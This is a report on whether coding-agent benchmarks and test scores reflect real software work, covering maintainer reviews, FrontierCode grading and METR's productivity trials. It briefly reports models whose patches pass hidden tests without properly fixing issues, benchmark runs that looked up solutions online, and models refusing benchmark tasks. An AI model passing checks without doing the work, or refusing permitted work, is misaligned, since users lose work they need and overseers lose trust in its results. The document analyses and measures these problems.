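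The real requests were not especially short, averaging 1,427 characters compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in four benchmarks. A developer can paste in a long error message and still leave out what the program should do instead. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* gives an extreme example from CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its engineers' sessions. The whole request is a stack trace (the report a program prints when it crashes) followed by the word "fix".

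Suppose the owner of an online shop writes, "Some customers are getting charged twice, please fix." Before this request can be a benchmark task, someone has to add several things to it, and each addition leaves less work for the agent.

| What the benchmark's author adds | What the agent no longer has to do |
|---|---|
| The cause: impatient customers press "Pay" twice | Search the payment records for a pattern, or ask the owner for examples |
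| A rule: two requests for one order must produce one charge and the same receipt | Choose between disabling the button, rejecting the second charge and refunding it later |
| A boundary: leave subscription renewals alone | Notice that renewals may have the same fault, and ask about them |
| A stand-in for the card company on the test machine | Work with an outside service without charging anybody by accident |
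| Hidden tests that send each order twice | Decide what evidence would show that the fault is gone |

After these additions, the job may take only a few lines of code. The benchmark also ends when the agent submits them, while the shop still has to refund past customers and watch the next day's payments. The author had good reasons for every addition, since a grading program needs a fixed rule to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the score mostly measures how well an agent carries out somebody else's decision.

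### Experiments that change one feature

#### Barer requests

Kim and colleagues tested how missing information affects models' performance on 381 SWE-bench tasks (192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests). They rewrote each description in the casual style of the real requests, keeping only the problem statement and sometimes minor context. They left the code and hidden tests unchanged. Seven models attempted each version three times in mini-SWE-agent.

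Every model scored lower on the rewritten requests, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The drops ranged from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 (34.1% to 30.1%) to 8.0 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro (53.9% to 45.9%). Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on feature requests.

The researchers then tested four of the models, removing one kind of information at a time. The casual style alone made no consistent difference. For bug fixes, removing the reproduction steps, the details of the user's system and the minor context lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total. Removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0. The shop owner would therefore help the agent more by writing "charge them once and show the first receipt" than by listing the browsers involved.

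Some of the 8-point loss probably came from agents that misunderstood the problem, but some may have come from agents that chose a reasonable behaviour different from the one in the hidden tests. A user might have accepted that behaviour or corrected it with one more message, but the experiment did not allow follow-up messages. The study also left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which might infer more from the code or already handle bare requests so well that there is less to lose.

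#### Other languages and unfamiliar code

*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions of SWE-bench for Java and other languages, for bugs that users report with a picture, and for new features. Changing the language seems to make little difference to the strongest models' scores. Claude Mythos 5 scored only 3.3 points lower on the nine-language version than on SWE-bench Verified, although the two versions also contain different bugs.

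In one *ProgramBench* experiment (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild each program in a different language from the original. This restriction should make it harder to reproduce remembered code. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did clearly worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and most of the others barely changed. Python became the most common choice, so the rule may have pushed some models towards a language that suited them better.

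The effect of private code is harder to isolate. A researcher can rewrite an issue without changing the project, but cannot make Django unfamiliar to a model that has trained on it. Researchers usually compare different tasks instead. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models such as OpenAI's o3-mini could repair most issues on SWE-bench but did worse on issues from outside it. In Specific Labs' small test on licensed business code, Claude Fable 5.1's success rate was also lower, at less than half its rate on SWE-bench Pro, but the business tasks may be harder.

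#### One change after another

SWE-bench restores the human-written code before every task, so a bad change affects only one task. In a real project, the change stays and the next one has to build on it. *SWE-CI* (2026) argues that only a series of changes that build on each other can show whether an agent writes maintainable code, because poor structure causes problems when the requirements change.

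*SlopCodeBench* (2026) cites a study by Deng and colleagues that chained agents' code across 98 milestones and found that pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. A single chain can't show how much of the fall comes from inherited code and how much from harder tasks. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated the two effects by giving an agent the same later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own.

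The SWE-Maintain benchmark has 100 sequences of three changes each, drawn from 50 Python projects. The researchers first applied the developers' changes in order and confirmed that earlier tests kept passing, except where developers had deliberately changed the tested behaviour. They then ran five coding systems with two underlying models and obtained 1,996 paired results.

Agents' solve rate was 5.6 points lower when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. The gap was 14.0 points when they also had to pass the tests for all the earlier changes. In one sequence, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote code that split an input into lines incorrectly and failed the hidden tests. It solved the next task when it started from the developers' code but failed when it started from its own, because it reused the faulty logic.

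The problem with the agents' code was more likely unfixed bugs than poor organisation. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9% of the attempts built on them ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests and did not already solve the next task, agents did 2.7 points better than when they started from the developers' code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1).

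This is good news about the quality of the agents' working code, at least over short periods. The median reference change was only 17 lines and the median project had 1,744 lines of Python, so bad structure had little chance to build up over two earlier changes. The setting is also harsher than a supervised project in one respect, because the agents never saw the hidden tests that failed. In a company, a reviewer or customer might report the fault before the next change.

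### How newer tests try to close the gap

The percentages below count different things, such as whole tasks, single tests and partial credit, so they can't be compared down the column.

| Test | Amount of work | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 tasks, up to 8 hours each | 64.8% of tasks (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| ProgramBench | 200 programs to rebuild | 87.6% of hidden tests on 166 programs (Claude Fable 5.1) |
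| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 tasks, up to 20 hours each | 0.57 out of 1 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| CursorBench 4.1 | Multi-file tasks, number not stated | 65.4% (Gemini 4 Neon, extra-high effort) |

#### Terminal-Bench

An agent in Terminal-Bench works through a command line, where it can configure machines, repair databases and train models as well as edit code. Terminal-Bench 3.0, released in July 2026, allows internet access but tells agents not to look up solutions. Most of the stricter set-ups in the SWE-bench family block internet access. Terminal-Bench 3.0's tasks span seven domains, and some require agents to produce mathematical proofs, music scores or designs for machine parts. That breadth suits a test of general computer work, but tasks such as writing music scores may matter little to a team that maintains a payroll program.

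Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed in August with longer time limits and eight fewer tasks. The maintainers dropped two tasks because models refused them and two because solutions had become public. Removing refused tasks gives a cleaner measure of ability, but customers still have to find another way to do the work a model refuses. The tasks come with complete instructions and a checking program, so an agent rarely has to find out what somebody wants.

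#### ProgramBench

Bug-fixing tests leave little room for design. In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds an existing program and makes all the design decisions, including which language to use, how to divide the code into files and how to handle errors. The median original program has 8,635 lines of code. In May 2026, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested fully rebuilt any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs.

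Yang and colleagues advise using the percentage of tests passed, such as Fable 5.1's 87.6%, only to compare models, because a single failed test can mean a fundamental fault and the percentage does not reliably reflect how much of the software works.

The agent has to discover what the program should do, but it can always run the original to find out. Yang and colleagues compare this to questioning a product manager, though real product managers change their minds and sometimes don't know the answer. The hidden tests also don't measure how the code is structured, so the models lost nothing for putting everything in one file with long functions, which Yang and colleagues often observed. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page lists a separate design test, LibraryDesignBench, which measures whether other agents can use the code libraries an agent has designed. Opus 5.5 leads it with 48.9%.

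#### FrontierSWE

Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark whose tasks include rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig, decoding speech from brain recordings and training a weather forecasting model. Each task allows up to 20 hours, so the benchmark tests persistence far better than a five-line fix does, but its tasks are also much further from most programmers' routine work. It has 34 tasks in five areas, so a specialist may find only a handful relevant.

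#### CursorBench

CursorBench comes closest to the way people phrase requests. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains that Cursor traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it, then uses the request as the task and the code as the reference answer. Cursor keeps the descriptions short and uses AI agents to grade the results, since a vague request can have many good answers. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* also describes keeping instructions brief, at a third the length of those in SWE-bench Pro.

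The tasks have also moved beyond bug fixes. In version 3.1, Cursor added planning, code review and questions about how a codebase works. It later added investigations and tests of whether the agent understands the user's intent. On the current version, Gemini 4 Neon at its best setting costs $10.67 per task. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort scores 61.3% and costs $48.11.

If tasks start from committed code, they exclude failed requests and work that engineers never gave to an agent. The engineers all work at Cursor, which makes coding agents, and may phrase requests better than a typical customer. Jain acknowledges that every task still fits into one session.

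#### Long-term maintenance

SWE-Maintain and related benchmarks test work that a single session cannot cover. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) replays a project's history as a series of dependent tasks, so an early shortcut can cause problems later. SlopCodeBench measures how wordy code becomes and how much its structure erodes as requirements change. Snorkel AI's listing for SlopCodeBench ranks GPT-5.5 first, at 28.06%, but the leading entries are all older GPT models, so the score is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

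These tests compress months of maintenance into a series of written requests. They leave out the time between requests, when users report odd behaviour, an outside service changes its rules, or the only person who understood the billing code leaves.

### Whether a narrow test can still rank models

Despite these differences, a buyer can still argue that the score is a good way to choose a model. A model that is better at small Python bugs may also be better at vague requests and large designs, because the same general ability helps with all three. Several of the results above support this.

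Kim and colleagues compared seven models, and 19 of the 21 possible pairs kept the same order when the requests became less detailed. Both exceptions involved MiMo V2.5 Pro, which rose from fourth to second by overtaking two models that had been no more than a point ahead. The paper reports that the gap between MiMo V2.5 Pro and one of those models, Qwen3.7 Plus, shifted by a statistically significant 3.7 points, but the average scores in its table imply a shift of only 1.5 points.

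Results on Terminal-Bench are similar. Six models have scores on both version 2.1 and the much harder version 3.0, and 12 of the 15 pairs of models ranked in the same order on both. The three pairs that switched were at most 1.1 points apart on the older version. But the gaps between models changed a lot. For example, Claude Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0.

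Terminal-Bench 4.0 and CursorBench 4.1 differ in their tasks, graders and style of requests. Six models have published scores on both benchmarks at the same effort setting.

| Model and effort | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | CursorBench 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 64.8% | 58.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, maximum | 61.8% | 54.4% |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | 37.6% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 37.3% | 40.9% |
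| Grok 4.6, high | 20.3% | 41.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, extra high | 14.5% | 34.6% |

Only one of the 15 pairs changes order between Terminal-Bench and CursorBench. GPT-5.6 Sol beats Grok 4.6 by 17 points on Terminal-Bench but trails it by 0.4 on CursorBench. A team choosing between the two based on Terminal-Bench would expect GPT-5.6 Sol to have a large advantage, which does not appear on requests from Cursor's engineers. The two tests use different harnesses, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

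Agreement between benchmarks is only indirect evidence about real work. To show that a narrow test ranks models as real jobs would, a buyer needs scores for the same models, in the same harness and at the same effort, on both the test and a representative sample of those jobs. Several of the models should be similar in ability, because buyers usually choose between close competitors and almost any test will separate a strong model from a very weak one. The buyer also needs to repeat the comparison as new models appear, since a developer can train for a popular benchmark until its ranking no longer matches the ranking on real jobs.

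Cursor has some of this evidence. Jain reports that CursorBench rankings match developers' experience in the product more closely than public benchmarks do, and that on some public tests a small model such as Claude Haiku could match or beat GPT-5. But Jain says only that Cursor measured experience by combining signals about interaction and output quality, and Cursor chose those signals and built the benchmark. An outside group could test the claim if Cursor released the signals for each model, or if several companies randomly assigned their own incoming requests to different models and recorded the results.

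## Whether maintainers would accept code that passes the tests

SWE-bench uses tests, rather than a maintainer's decision, to judge code. For a study published in March 2026, METR asked maintainers whether they would merge code that AI models had submitted for SWE-bench Verified tasks from their projects. Because the tasks and the code stayed the same, the study isolates the effect of having maintainers judge the code, which a comparison of two benchmarks can't do.

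### How METR ran the reviews

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, a tool for running tests. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The AI submissions came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI submissions on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood before the original fix. They either accepted each submission or requested changes, giving the main reason. They also estimated, as a percentage, how far each submission had progressed towards something they would merge. METR did not tell them who had written the code, and it mixed in 47 of the human patches that originally solved the tasks.

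Some conditions differed from an ordinary review. The automatic checks that usually run on a new pull request don't work on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the submissions had passed a set of tests. Two other differences favoured the AI code. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any, and it deleted debugging files the agents had left behind.

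Of the 296 submissions, 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any code that failed the tests, and checked this with the 31 submissions that had failed. Maintainers found a valid fix for only one of the 27 issues these submissions covered. OpenAI's audit found a much larger share of unfair tests, but it looked at tasks that o3 kept failing, and METR did not pick its 31 submissions at random.

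### The human patches as a yardstick

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had already merged all of them. On average, they judged these patches to be about 90% of the way to mergeable. This suggests that many of their objections were about finishing touches, on which reviewers differ and standards change.

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that had previously been merged, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score and divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted a model's code on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate would be 50%. The test scores stay the same because all the human patches pass the tests.

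After this adjustment, test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than acceptance rates (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points (standard error 2.2).

| Average of the five models | Per 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| Code passes the hidden tests | 58 |
| Maintainers accept the code | 23 |
| Maintainers accept the code, adjusted | 33 |

Maintainers accepted about 39% of the code that passed, or 58% after the adjustment. METR summarises the adjusted result by saying that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing submissions. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the rejected share at half to two-thirds, depending on the model, which fits the unadjusted rates. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that about half would "never" get merged. "Never" is too strong,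 because reviewers who didn't accept a submission requested changes, and contributors usually respond to such requests.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches at the same rate as good human ones. It also corrects only for good patches that were rejected. If reviewers sometimes accept code that a colleague would have rejected, some of the 23 acceptances are too generous, and the adjustment magnifies that error.

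The 68% baseline comes from 47 patches, so its 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, and METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty. The average gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with one of 81%. Either gap would matter to someone who reads a test score as the share of jobs a model can finish.

### What the maintainers objected to

METR sorted the objections by seriousness. The mildest was poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The next was that the change fixed the issue but broke something else in the project. The most serious was that the change did not fix the issue properly, even though it had passed the tests. These cases overlap with the failures that weak hidden tests missed and that Yu and colleagues exposed by writing stronger ones. Better tests of behaviour would not,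 however, catch poor code quality.

Maintainers' objections varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing submissions to be fundamentally wrong. Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the tests, but maintainers accepted only a slightly larger share of its code, because many tasks that its predecessor had failed outright now ended in working code of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

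METR also converted both verdicts into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Passing submissions reviewed | Horizon by hidden tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

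GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by maintainers' decisions, so a team that chose it over Claude Opus 4 for its slightly higher test score would have got code that maintainers were less likely to accept. The exact horizons in minutes are unreliable, because most SWE-bench Verified tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths, which makes a two-minute horizon an extrapolation, and because the human times are estimates. METR stands by the general conclusion that horizons are much longer when measured by the tests than by maintainers' decisions.

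### A firm gap and a doubtful trend

METR found the gap in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest submissions, so it is unclear whether the larger gap there reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's strictness. The gap remained, at 20.6 points, when METR counted only models that led the field at their release.

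The study also found that acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year after the adjustment. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When only the leading models are included, which excludes GPT-5, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores. METR calls the evidence for a slower rise weak.

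Even if acceptance rates reliably rose more slowly than test scores, that would not suggest that newer models were getting better at tests while their code became less acceptable. METR's adjusted and unadjusted figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance rates by about 18. If maintainers had always accepted 58% of passing code, a 28-point rise in test scores would have raised acceptance by 16 points, slightly less than the actual rise. The slower growth in points is therefore consistent with the accepted share of passing code staying about the same. These projects look more like the invented company A at the start, where the score overstated success but tracked relative progress, than like company B.

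### How far the result carries

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors can revise a pull request after a reviewer comments on it. The people who wrote the 47 human patches had usually had that chance before the project merged their work, so METR declines to compare AI with people. It also does not claim that agents cannot pass review. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and telling the agent to follow the project's style guide would be an obvious start.

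The maintainers' progress estimates give some idea of how much feedback might help. Out of every 100 tasks, they accepted the code for about 23 and judged it more than 80% complete for about 34, including those 23. So roughly 11 of the passing submissions they rejected might have been accepted after a comment or two. Another 24 needed more work, so much of the gap between passing the tests and satisfying maintainers remains even at METR's lower threshold of 80%.

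Other limits are harder to assess. Reviewers had no automatic checks, so they may have missed faults that the project's tools would have caught, or become more suspicious of every patch. Some may have recognised a human patch, since it is part of the project they maintain. If so, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. Models pass the tests as often on the sample as on the whole benchmark, but the sample has no tasks from Django, which supplies nearly half the benchmark. All the submissions came through one harness, in runs that tend to score lower than the developers' own.

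METR criticizes the naive reading of benchmark scores, in which a score of 60% means that a model can resolve 60% of real issues. It says explicitly that benchmarks are not worthless and that it has no objection to people using them to compare models. It advises forecasters to treat the scores as one piece of evidence among several.

An earlier METR study, from 2025, also compared test results with human judgement. Its human solutions averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample. It covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code, knowing that an AI had written it and without human patches for comparison. METR considers the newer results more reliable but not strictly comparable with the older ones. The newer results are still a limited guide for anyone planning to give an agent a whole feature, because they cover small fixes and a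 500-line change gives a maintainer far more to object to.

The most serious limit of the 2026 study is that its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from late 2025. Claude Fable 5 scores 95% on SWE-bench Verified. If maintainers still accepted 58% of passing code, they would accept its solutions to about 55% of the tasks, but there is no good reason to assume that the acceptance rate has stayed the same through a year of rapid progress.

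No published study appears to have repeated the blind maintainer review with models from 2026. The closest recent work is *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). In this Epoch AI report, six models, including those two, attempted real tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for employees. That standard is relevant because it was set by people who would have to use the results. But a research group's assignments are not bug fixes, and a model that falls short of an employee's standard could still write plenty of code that a maintainer would merge.

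### FrontierCode: maintainers' standards as a marking scheme

Maintainer reviews are slow, and each new model requires another paid round. For FrontierCode, the benchmark that supplied some of the scores in the Fable cards, the company Cognition instead has maintainers write down their standards once for each task. The grading system then applies those standards to every model.

For the first version, released in June 2026, Cognition worked with more than 20 developers who maintain 36 open-source projects. They spent over 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks. Some tasks combine several past pull requests, and others start from a free-form request. The agent gets a short description and the project's general rules on testing and style. It has to infer the rest, much as a human contributor would.

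The grading covers more than behaviour.

| What a maintainer would ask | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Hidden tests; on open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts them to the names and wording in the submission |
| Does it break anything or violate the project's formatting rules? | The project's own build, test and style commands |
| Do the agent's new tests detect the problem? | The system runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
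| Does it touch only what it needs to? | Limits on which files and how many lines may change, sometimes with a language model checking the location |
| Is the code well made? | A language model reviews it against a written criterion |

Running an agent's own tests on the original code shows whether they detect the bug it fixed. If an agent fixes Django's username bug and adds a test, that test should fail on the old validator. A test that passes on both versions would not have caught the bug. METR's reviewers had to ignore test writing, though it is part of a contributor's job.

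Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge code that fails it, or a lesser point of quality. A submission that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. For example, a submission that misses only points of style worth a fifth of the total weight scores 80%.

Cognition gives an example from a C++ program that checks data files. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the screen, and then use it for every warning in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 did this correctly for warnings of one line. For longer ones, it consistently wrote code of this form:

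```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only with older files.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the program's error output, and the new function sends its text there too. Both lines therefore appear on the screen, and no test of the program's behaviour would fail. But if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first half of every long warning would go to the file and the second half would stay on the screen. The maintainer made the correct form a blocking requirement, so the submission scores zero.

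The objection is sound, since the function exists to prevent this sort of scattered behaviour. But FrontierCode, like METR's study, grades the first draft, so the zero is harsher than an ordinary review, where the maintainer would leave a comment and the contributor would correct the lines in a few minutes.

The task authors tested the marking schemes by trying to pass them with deliberately bad solutions, then trying to write a good alternative that would be wrongly rejected. They also had to write four solutions of differing quality to see whether the scores spread out. Cognition says the benchmark has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-bench Pro, meaning that it accepts far fewer wrong solutions. Elsewhere in the post, the 81% refers to all misclassifications, including good solutions rejected, and the comparison is with leading benchmarks in general. A reader cannot tell which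 claim the figure supports.

### The latest FrontierCode scores

The 150 original tasks form three nested sets, with the 50 hardest called Diamond and the 100 hardest called Main. At the launch on June 8, Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on the full set. A day later, Fable 5 scored 29.3% on Diamond. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 no longer reports Diamond scores, only those for Main and the full set. It also gives zero to any run that looked up the solution online.

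Version 2.0 followed on October 27. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and include security fixes and performance work, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. It also has 43% more blockers, many of which test what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if the description mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, a thorough agent fixes both. The table combines Cognition's figures with those in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

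| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 (Main) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | no figure |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | no figure |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 50.9% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |

Fable 5.2 scored almost 17 points higher than its predecessor, which came out about two months earlier. This suggests that models are improving quickly at the things METR's maintainers complained about, but the score combines quality with correctness, so it is unclear which improved more.

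Raising the effort setting from extra-high to maximum did not improve the model's score. According to Aleinikov's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), the model scored 49.1% at extra-high effort, which cost $14.19 per task, and 45.7% at maximum effort, which cost $44.70 per task.

Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of its code. Failed submissions score zero and passing ones score at most full marks, so the pass rate is at least as high as the overall score. If the passing submissions received 85% of the available weight on average, about 58% of all its submissions would have passed. Epoch AI notes that Cognition reports the pass rate separately. That rate is more comparable to METR's acceptance rate than the score is.

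FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers had found subtle faults in the original. In one case, an AI agent checking a task found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. Correcting the references improves the grading, but it also means that some of the merged code might fail the benchmark. METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of merged human patches, which gave a baseline for interpreting their verdicts on the models. Cognition's launch post gives no such baseline, so readers can't tell how far a score of 49.1% is below what a competent human contributor would get.

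Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 34.3% on FrontierCode's Main set, but the gap doesn't isolate the effect of maintainers' standards because the tasks, instructions and grading all differ. A more useful figure would be the share of FrontierCode submissions that worked correctly and failed only on scope or quality.

Cognition has a financial interest in these results because it sells Devin, a coding agent, and trains its own coding models. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the new model's score on FrontierCode 1.1, which was within a point of Fable 5.1's at a much lower price. Devin also offers other companies' models, and *Claude Fable 5 available in Devin* (2026) mentions that model's top FrontierCode score. Cognition did publish version 2.0 with SWE-2 in sixth place out of eight models, which suggests it did not build the test to flatter its own product. However, outsiders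 cannot check the marking schemes because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI, which labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

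## What happens when developers use agents on their own repositories

Even code that maintainers accept may not save time, because getting it from an agent can take longer than writing it by hand. To find out whether agents save time, researchers have to compare how long developers take with and without AI.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the best-known comparison, a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 developers of large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

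Each developer listed real issues that needed work and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long they worked on each issue, including time spent on changes after review. The 246 issues took two hours on average. Because the developers defined the issues before the coin flip, AI could not appear to save time by leading them to split a job into smaller pieces.

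| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The 95% interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The developers predicted fairly well how long tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They were wrong mainly about the difference AI made, and they were still wrong after weeks of using it.

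Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: overoptimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size and complexity, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. They warn that the evidence on any single cause is only suggestive.

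They also warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could speed people up a lot. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) adds that the agent in the trial had limited abilities and that developers worked with it interactively instead of leaving it to finish alone. As a measure of AI, the trial is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still strong evidence that developers can misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

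### How an 80% score can go with a slowdown

On some of the trial's projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet by themselves could often write the core of a solution, but they typically left out documentation and tests or broke style rules. An agent can therefore do well on hidden tests and still leave its user with plenty of work.

In an invented example, a maintainer has ten bugs to fix, each of which would take 30 minutes by hand. The agent's code passes the hidden tests for eight of them, a score of 80%, but three of those eight fixes need changes before the maintainer can merge them. The table gives the minutes for each bug.

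| Result | Bugs | Request | Wait | Review | Repair | Total per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to merge | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
| Passes the tests but needs changes | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 39 |
| Fails, so the maintainer starts again | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 30 | 54 |

The ten bugs take the maintainer 345 minutes with the agent, 15% longer than the 300 minutes they take without it. Even if the agent had a perfect score and all ten fixes were ready to merge, they would take 240 minutes, a saving of only 20%, because the maintainer would still have to write the requests, wait and review.

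The same agent would be much more useful to a newcomer who needs 90 minutes per bug. With the same times for requests, waiting, review and minor repairs, the ten bugs would take 465 minutes instead of 900, a saving of 48%. A newcomer would probably review more slowly, which would reduce the saving.

The result also depends on what the maintainer does while the agent works. If the maintainer used the 80 minutes of waiting for something else, the task would take 265 minutes of their time, a 12% saving instead of a 15% loss. Developers in METR's trial spent only about 4% of their time waiting, so they had little to gain from doing this. An agent that works alone for an hour frees much more of its user's time.

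### The follow-up and the tasks it missed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and they now took 18% less time on tasks with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

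METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part in the study. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit them.

Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding 20-hour tasks that AI could finish in two. Omitting such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 36 hours to 17.2, or by 52%, but a trial that leaves out the long task would measure a reduction of only 5%.

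The first trial also had this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The problem grew as developers came to expect more from AI. Some also left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

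*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) is a reanalysis that explores how much the selection might matter. It raises the estimated overall speedup from about 6% to about 20% by giving more weight to the kinds of tasks and developers that seemed to benefit most. It uses values deliberately chosen to favour large speedups, so the 20% illustrates how much of a speedup selection could hide and is not a best guess.

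METR is changing the design. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or set the tasks itself. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

### Whole tasks and parallel agents

Both trials may have missed gains from running several agents at once, because METR designed them to time one task at a time. To study newer ways of working, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time the person actively spent. By these estimates, the work would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, depending on the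 person. The staff member with the highest figure averaged 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

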